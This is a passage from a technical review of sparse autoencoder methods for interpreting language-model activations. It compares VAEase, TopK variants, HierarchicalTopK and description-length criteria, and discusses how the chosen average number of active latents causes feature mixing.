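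$$\frac{\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{2\gamma} + \frac{d}{2}\ln\gamma + \frac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big),$$

leaving out a constant. Training also learns $\gamma$, which settles near the average squared error per entry. The last sum is zero for a latent with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, which is pure noise. Any latent that carries information needs a small $\sigma$, and reducing $\sigma$ to 0.1 costs about 1.8. An unused latent therefore becomes noise, while each useful one adds to the loss.

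In a plain VAE, that noise goes into the decoder. The decoder has no simple way to tell which latents are noise for a given input, so it usually gives an unused latent a weight of zero, which switches it off for every input. The VAE ends up with the same active latents everywhere. Lu and colleagues fix this by multiplying each draw by $1 - \sigma$ before decoding:

$$\tilde z_j = (1 - \sigma_j)\, z_j.$$

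The decoder receives a value near 0 from a noisy latent, whose $\sigma$ is near 1, and an almost unchanged value from an informative latent, whose $\sigma$ is near 0. The same latent can now be active for one input and inactive for another.

Their main theorem concerns data that lie on several manifolds, where manifold $i$ has dimension $r_i$. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, the best solutions reconstruct the data perfectly and use exactly $r_i$ active latents on almost every point of manifold $i$. Each active latent adds about $\frac12\ln(1/\gamma)$ to the loss, so the best solution uses as few as possible. But using fewer than $r_i$ leaves a reconstruction error, which the loss divides by $\gamma$, and $1/\gamma$ grows much faster than $\ln(1/\gamma)$. Lu and colleagues also prove that a plain VAE cannot always do this.

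Some of the theorem's conditions are unlikely to hold for language models. The data must lie on the manifolds without noise. The manifolds' dimensions must add up to no more than the number of latents, so 2,000 ten-dimensional manifolds would be too many for an SAE with 16,384 latents. The decoder must be able to follow curved manifolds, but SAEs for language models use a linear decoder, which cannot trace a circle with one latent. The theorem also describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach.

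### How well VAEase recovers known dimensions

Lu and colleagues tested VAEase on two synthetic datasets. One had three flat four-dimensional subspaces in a 40-dimensional space. The other had four curved manifolds, of dimensions 5, 5, 10 and 10, in a 100-dimensional space. All models reconstructed the data almost perfectly.

| Method | Active latents, flat subspaces | Active latents, curved manifolds |
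|---|---|---|
| True dimensions | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 10, 10 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |
| Plain VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |
| TopK | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |

VAEase was within one latent of the true dimension every time. The plain VAE used 13 latents on every flat subspace, close to the sum of their dimensions. The comparison is less fair to TopK than it looks, because TopK had $k = 4$ on the flat subspaces, so no point could have more than four active latents. Lu and colleagues averaged each latent's activity over a whole manifold before counting, so TopK's count of 10 reflects its use of different latents for different points. This support switching is a weakness, but it isn't an error in the number of latents active at each point.

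A further test used an image generator trained on MNIST handwritten digits. The generator's input is 16 random numbers, so the set of images it produces has at most 16 dimensions. VAEase used 14.9 latents on average. Two methods for estimating dimension with diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise) gave 106 and 170.

But on the original MNIST digits, the active latents hardly varied. The sets for images of different digits differed by only 0.49 latents on average, out of about 16. Lu and colleagues had used the digits 1 and 8 as an example of inputs that should need different numbers of latents. On photographs of clothing, the sets for different classes differed by 2.1 latents out of about 12.

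For language models, Lu and colleagues used 2.1 million activations from a Pythia model, each with 512 entries, and the usual linear decoder. VAEase had a reconstruction error of 39.5 with 22.5 active latents on average, compared with 45.1 for TopK with 30 and 46.2 for the L1 penalty with 38.2. But the dictionary had only 300 latents, fewer than the 512 entries in each activation, so we can't tell from this experiment whether VAEase would keep its lead in dictionaries of the usual size. They left the interpretability of the latents out of scope.

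### Dimension, norm and noise

All of these rules give a higher count when more features of the same strength are present, but they differ when only the norm or the noise changes. The table gives the counts for four made-up activations, assuming that the directions are orthogonal, each has its own latent, and the scores are accurate. Matching pursuit has a tolerance of 0.25. VAEase has $\gamma = 0.01$, so a latent lowers the loss only if its feature is stronger than about 0.21.

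| Activation | Norm matching | Matching pursuit | VAEase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features of strength 1 and two of strength 0.15 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Twice as many features of each strength | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| The original four features, each twice as strong | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The original four features, plus 0.1 in each of 100 other directions | 104 | 98 | 2 |

Norm matching counts every direction present, so doubling all the strengths does not change the count. The count can still correlate with the norm across tokens, because activations with more features usually have larger norms. Lee and colleagues note the extreme case where every active feature has strength 1 and the squared norm is roughly the number of features. Noise is a bigger problem, because it also adds directions and the rule has no setting for how much of the activation to leave unexplained.

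The number of latents that matching pursuit and VAEase use depends on the activation's norm, because a larger norm lifts weak features above a fixed cutoff. Dividing every activation by its norm before training would remove this effect, and so would a relative tolerance in matching pursuit. Neither change would stop matching pursuit from adding latents to fit noise. A tolerance of 1.05 would leave out all the noise in the last row, but it would also drop one of the two strong features in the first activation, which has no noise.

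Like a threshold, VAEase leaves out the noise in the last row because the noise in each direction is too weak to justify a latent. It would also leave out a real feature spread thinly over 100 directions. Its advantage over a hand-picked threshold is that training sets $\gamma$ from the reconstruction error. But all tokens share one $\gamma$, so if some activations are much noisier than average, VAEase will use latents to represent their noise.

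## Choosing the average number of active latents

Even when the number of active latents varies between tokens, the designer still chooses the average, through $k$ in BatchTopK, the target in SoftSAE, the limits of the curve in AdaptiveK, and the penalty $\lambda$ in JumpReLU. With a stopping rule, the designer chooses an error tolerance instead. Norm matching should need neither choice, but its L0 still depended on a loss weight.

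Reconstruction error can't determine the best $k$, because it falls smoothly as $k$ grows. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of their GPT-4 SAEs as a function of dictionary size and $k$. With 131,072 latents, it gives normalized errors of about 0.42, 0.37, 0.34 and 0.30 for $k$ of 32, 64, 128 and 256, so each doubling lowers the error by about a tenth. Most papers therefore report results at several values of L0 and treat the choice as neutral. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, ICML 2026) argues that there is a correct L0 and that an SAE trained at any other L0 learns the wrong latents.

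### Artificial activations with a known L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations from 50 features whose directions were at right angles to each other in a 100-dimensional space. The most common feature was present in 34.5% of samples and the rarest in 5%. A random correlation matrix made some pairs of features appear together more often than they would by chance and others less often. They give the average number of features per sample, the true L0, as 11, although the stated probabilities add up to about 9.9.

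They trained BatchTopK SAEs on this data at three values of L0. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly. At 5, every latent contained components of other features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. At 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined this mixing in a smaller model with five features and a true L0 of 2. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were not correlated with each other. They started an SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it at an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes only the average L0. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first feature and no component of the other three. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative component, and when it was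 zero, there was no mixing.

Negative correlations are common in language because most subjects rarely come up together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter". They suspect that such components help explain why steering, which changes a model's output by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations, often works badly.

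### Why the wrong dictionary has the lower error

The L0 of 5 is too low for the correct dictionary to reconstruct the data well. On 100,000 samples, the SAE trained at that L0 had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the true features as its latents, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88.

Two features are enough to explain this. Suppose that features A and B each have strength 1, and that the budget often leaves out B's latent when both are present. Now tilt A's latent slightly by adding a tenth of B's direction and rescaling the result to length one. The squared errors change as follows:

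| Features present | Active latents | Error, correct latent for A | Error, tilted latent for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A only | 1 | 0.80 |
| A | A only | 0 | 0.01 |
| A and B | A and B | 0 | 0.02 |

For a tilt of size $\varepsilon$, the gain in the first row is about $2\varepsilon$, while the losses in the other rows are proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, however rarely the first case occurs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for a TopK SAE with any number of orthogonal features. If a latent sometimes fires while another feature is present and left out, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent will move away from it even if training starts there.

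They say that the tilt reverses for features that tend to exclude each other, as in the experiment, but their proof doesn't show this. The slope in the proof is proportional to $-m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. Both strengths are positive, so without an offset, latents should always tilt towards the missing feature. The proof leaves out the SAE's constant offset, which probably explains the difference. The offset can add the average amount of every feature to every reconstruction, so a latent only has to supply the deviation from that average on the samples where it fires. That deviation is positive, negative or zero depending on the correlation.

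Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. In the toy model, the correct dictionary had a higher error than the trained SAE at every L0 below 11, so researchers using this comparison would reject a method that found the true features. Even an SAE trained at an L0 of 1 had a lower error than the correct dictionary, although its latents looked almost nothing like the features. Likewise, in the comparisons on Gemma-2-2B by Stępień and colleagues, SoftSAE's lower FVE at a target L0 of 40 doesn't show that its dictionary is worse if the correct L0 is well above 40.

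*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a similar gap between reconstruction and correctness on a larger scale. The data came from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with a true L0 of 34, and the SAEs had 4,096 latents and L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best despite reconstructing poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs improved their reconstruction by fitting the interference between overlapping directions, without learning the true features. Matching pursuit's falling error on real activations may therefore not mean that it is learning the true features, although the SAEs in this benchmark used a fixed number of steps instead of an error tolerance.

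An L0 that is too high is easier to correct than one that is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs whose L0 moved gradually to 11 and stayed there for the last 5,000 steps. The one that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end. They think latents that mix features form a local minimum that training can't easily leave, and that a high L0 creates no comparable pressure to mix them.

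### Detecting mixed latents from the dictionary

A language model doesn't come with a list of its true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. Their measure, decoder pairwise cosine similarity, is the average absolute similarity between the directions $d_i$ of all pairs of latents in a dictionary of $h$:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert.$$

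If features are at right angles and each latent matches one of them, every term is zero. If two latents also contain components $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of the same third feature, their similarity becomes $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. For example, a component of 0.3 in each gives a similarity of 0.09.

In the toy model with 50 features, the measure, averaged over five training runs, was lowest at an L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest at 11 when the 50 features had to share 40 dimensions. JumpReLU SAEs gave the same minimum, and a wide range of penalties $\lambda$ produced an L0 near 11, so the choice of penalty for JumpReLU may matter less than it seems.

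The correct L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on average. A wider SAE can represent more features, so it should generally have a higher L0. Even at 7.6, the 25-latent SAEs mixed some of the remaining features into their latents, because the dictionary had no latents for those features.

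In a real model, features overlap, so the measure never reaches zero. Random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. Two latents that share a feature would each need a component of about 0.13 along it to produce a similarity that large, so the measure would probably miss slight mixing.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and did three runs at each L0. They compared the similarity measure with sparse probing (probing with only a few latents) on more than 100 tasks.

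On the Llama model, the measure had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range above that, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look for the elbow, the point where the sharp rise begins as L0 decreases. The elbow was near an L0 of 200 in both models, and sparse probing performance also peaked there. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

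They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low, and suggest using it alongside probing where labelled tasks exist. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training by estimating the measure's slope every 100 steps. This worked in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because the measure responds slowly to changes in L0 and is nearly flat above the correct value.

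If 200 is about right, most published SAEs are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked the SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring them, and found that most had an L0 below 100. The evidence for 200 is much weaker than the evidence for 11 in the toy model, because it comes from two curves that change at about the same place in two small models. Gao and colleagues' results on GPT-2 Small also support a moderately high $k$, but not on every measure. As $k$ increased, single latents became better at detecting known concepts and removing a latent affected fewer output tokens, but latents became harder to explain by short patterns of tokens. The first two trends reversed at $k = 512$, which is close to the number of entries in a GPT-2 Small activation (768).

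The correct average probably depends on the text as well. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens in a passage are harder to reconstruct, and they suspect that the activations at those tokens contain more features. If so, an SAE trained on passages longer than the 64 tokens they used would need a higher L0.

### Too high for some latents, too low for others

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compared BatchTopK SAEs with L0 values of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They projected ordinary activations onto each latent's direction and plotted the distribution of the projections. A latent that contains traces of many features should have larger projections, positive and negative, on arbitrary text. The distribution was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and narrow at 200. At 750, it was even narrower around zero than at 200, but it also had a large hump of projections above 10.

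Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at an L0 of 750 some latents have become cleaner while others have started to mix features, so the L0 is too high for some latents and too low for others. They attribute this to BatchTopK's use of a single threshold for all latents. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, did much better on sparse probing at high L0, and its similarity measure rose much less.

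The hump could also come from latents that are strongly active on much of the text, which would produce one even if their thresholds were right. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-2 SAEs start to learn many latents that fire on a large share of tokens at around $k = 256$, a third of the activation's dimension. For Gemma-2-2B, 750 is also about a third.

### What the true L0 implies for individual tokens

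Samples in the toy model contain different numbers of features. If the 50 features occurred independently, the count would have a standard deviation of about 2.7, so samples with 8 or 14 features would be common. An L0 of 11 is correct only as an average, and BatchTopK can give each sample a different number of latents.

The experiments vary the average number of active latents but don't compare ways of distributing them among samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained only BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and they expect the results to apply to TopK because it is so similar to BatchTopK. But their theorem suggests an important difference, because it applies to TopK whenever some samples contain more than $k$ features. At $k = 11$, perhaps two samples in five would, so a TopK SAE would still reduce its error by mixing features even though its $k$ equals the true average. The pressure to mix features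 would disappear only when $k$ was large enough for the most complex sample, and then the simpler samples would have many surplus latents.

There may be no single correct $k$ for a TopK SAE on such data. That would be a better reason to let the number of active latents vary between tokens than the small gains in FVE reported so far. Training TopK SAEs on the same 50 features would test this directly.

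### Training one SAE for several budgets

Since the correct L0 is uncertain, it would help to have one SAE that works at several. An ordinary TopK SAE doesn't. Gao and colleagues found that it overfits to the $k$ used in training and reconstructs activations poorly at other values. Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds up the reconstruction errors at more than one value of $k$:

$$L = \sum_i \alpha_i \,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{k_i} \rVert_2^2,$$

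where $\hat{x}_{k_i}$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ highest-scoring latents and the designer chooses the weights $\alpha_i$.

*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) extended this to every $k$ up to a maximum. Its method, HierarchicalTopK, sorts a token's latents by value, adds them to the reconstruction one at a time, and averages the error over all the partial sums. One pass through the SAE gives all these errors, so a training step takes about as long as with ordinary TopK. Averaging over only every eighth value of $k$ worked equally well.

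Balagansky and colleagues trained one such SAE with a maximum L0 of 128 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At every L0 up to 128, it explained at least as much variance as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at 32, 64 and 128. The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 128 did badly when run with fewer active latents, and many of their latents almost never fired in that setting. BatchTopK kept improving when run with more active latents than in training, up to 512, which they attribute to the number of active latents per token varying during training.

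Another of their tests isolates the benefit of a varying count better than most comparisons because it keeps the dictionary the same. They ran each trained SAE at an L0 of 64, once with exactly 64 latents on every token and once with a single threshold that let the count vary. The threshold raised FVE by only 0.0013 for BatchTopK and lowered it from 0.8577 to 0.8511 for TopK, so the dictionary trained with a fixed count did not benefit from switching to a variable one.

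HierarchicalTopK seems likely to make feature mixing worse. If the correct L0 for this layer is around 200, all 128 terms in its loss use L0 values at which mixing lowers the error. Balagansky and colleagues report that the loss encourages accurate reconstruction even from a single latent. In the toy model, an SAE trained at an L0 of 1 had badly distorted latents. Some of the method's lead in explained variance may therefore come from mixing. Their automated interpretability score stayed almost the same between L0 values of 32 and 128, but it does not measure whether a latent's direction contains small components of other features.

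Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, train on the sum of the TopK errors for every $k$ that is a power of two, up to the dictionary size. They weight the errors equally in one version and give more weight to small $k$ in the other. They assume that different images need different numbers of concepts, but they train with the same $k$ values for every image. The number of active latents can vary between images only after training, when they drop the TopK rule and keep every latent with a positive score.

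Without the TopK rule, these SAEs are not very sparse. In the version that favours small $k$, about 17% of latents were active on an average image. The dictionary had eight latents for every entry in the activation, so about 1.4 latents were active per entry. The equally weighted version had about two per entry. Both versions reconstructed almost all of the variance, but with so many active latents, we can learn little about the latents from this. In a separate test with only $k = 128$ and $k = 256$ in the loss, the method gave a better trade-off between sparsity and error than TopK SAEs trained at either value.

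Unlike these methods, the nested dictionaries in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) vary the number of available latents rather than the number that may be active. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise trains nested SAEs together and applies the sparsity constraint only to the full set of latents.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) still trains a separate TopK SAE for each $k$, but adds a sparsity penalty after ten epochs of ordinary training. For each $k$, a search picks the penalty weight that makes latents respond most consistently to one concept without making reconstruction worse than it is with no penalty. The designer therefore has to choose both $k$ and the weight. If $k$ is below the correct L0, the reconstruction requirement could rule out a better dictionary.

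### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a criterion that takes both L0 and dictionary size into account. They treat an SAE as a way of sending an activation to someone who already has the decoder, and they prefer the SAE that needs the fewest bits. For each active latent, the sender has to say which of the $D$ latents it is, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and give its value, which takes $B$ bits. The description length per token is therefore at most about

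$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

A published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits to describe an activation at 7 bits per value. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. An SAE could also have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens and activate only the one that matches. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits, but they appear to have multiplied the bits for the latent's index by the bits for its value instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, roughly 600 more than the published SAE needs.

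One test of choosing the SAE with the shortest description compared SAEs of different sizes and L0 values on MNIST handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that many digits share. Wider and sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and narrower SAEs with a higher L0 had latents for small fragments.

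Minimizing description length can also discourage feature splitting, which a low L0 encourages. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, independently. An SAE with a latent for each has an L0 of 0.2. Adding a third latent for "A and B together" lowers L0 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.94 to 0.95 bits, counting only the information about which latents are active. If A and B instead appear together on 9% of tokens, the third latent shortens the description to 0.60 bits, so splitting is worthwhile.

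As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, the criterion can't be used to choose an L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because it requires all the SAEs being compared to have nearly the same error. With $D$ fixed, the formula is proportional to L0, so the sparsest SAE always has the shortest description, however badly it reconstructs the activation. The designer has to decide first how much error to accept, which is the same choice a stopping rule requires. The formula also depends only on the average count, so at the same error it gives the same length to an SAE that uses 65 latents on every token and to one that uses 30 on half of the tokens and 100 on the rest.
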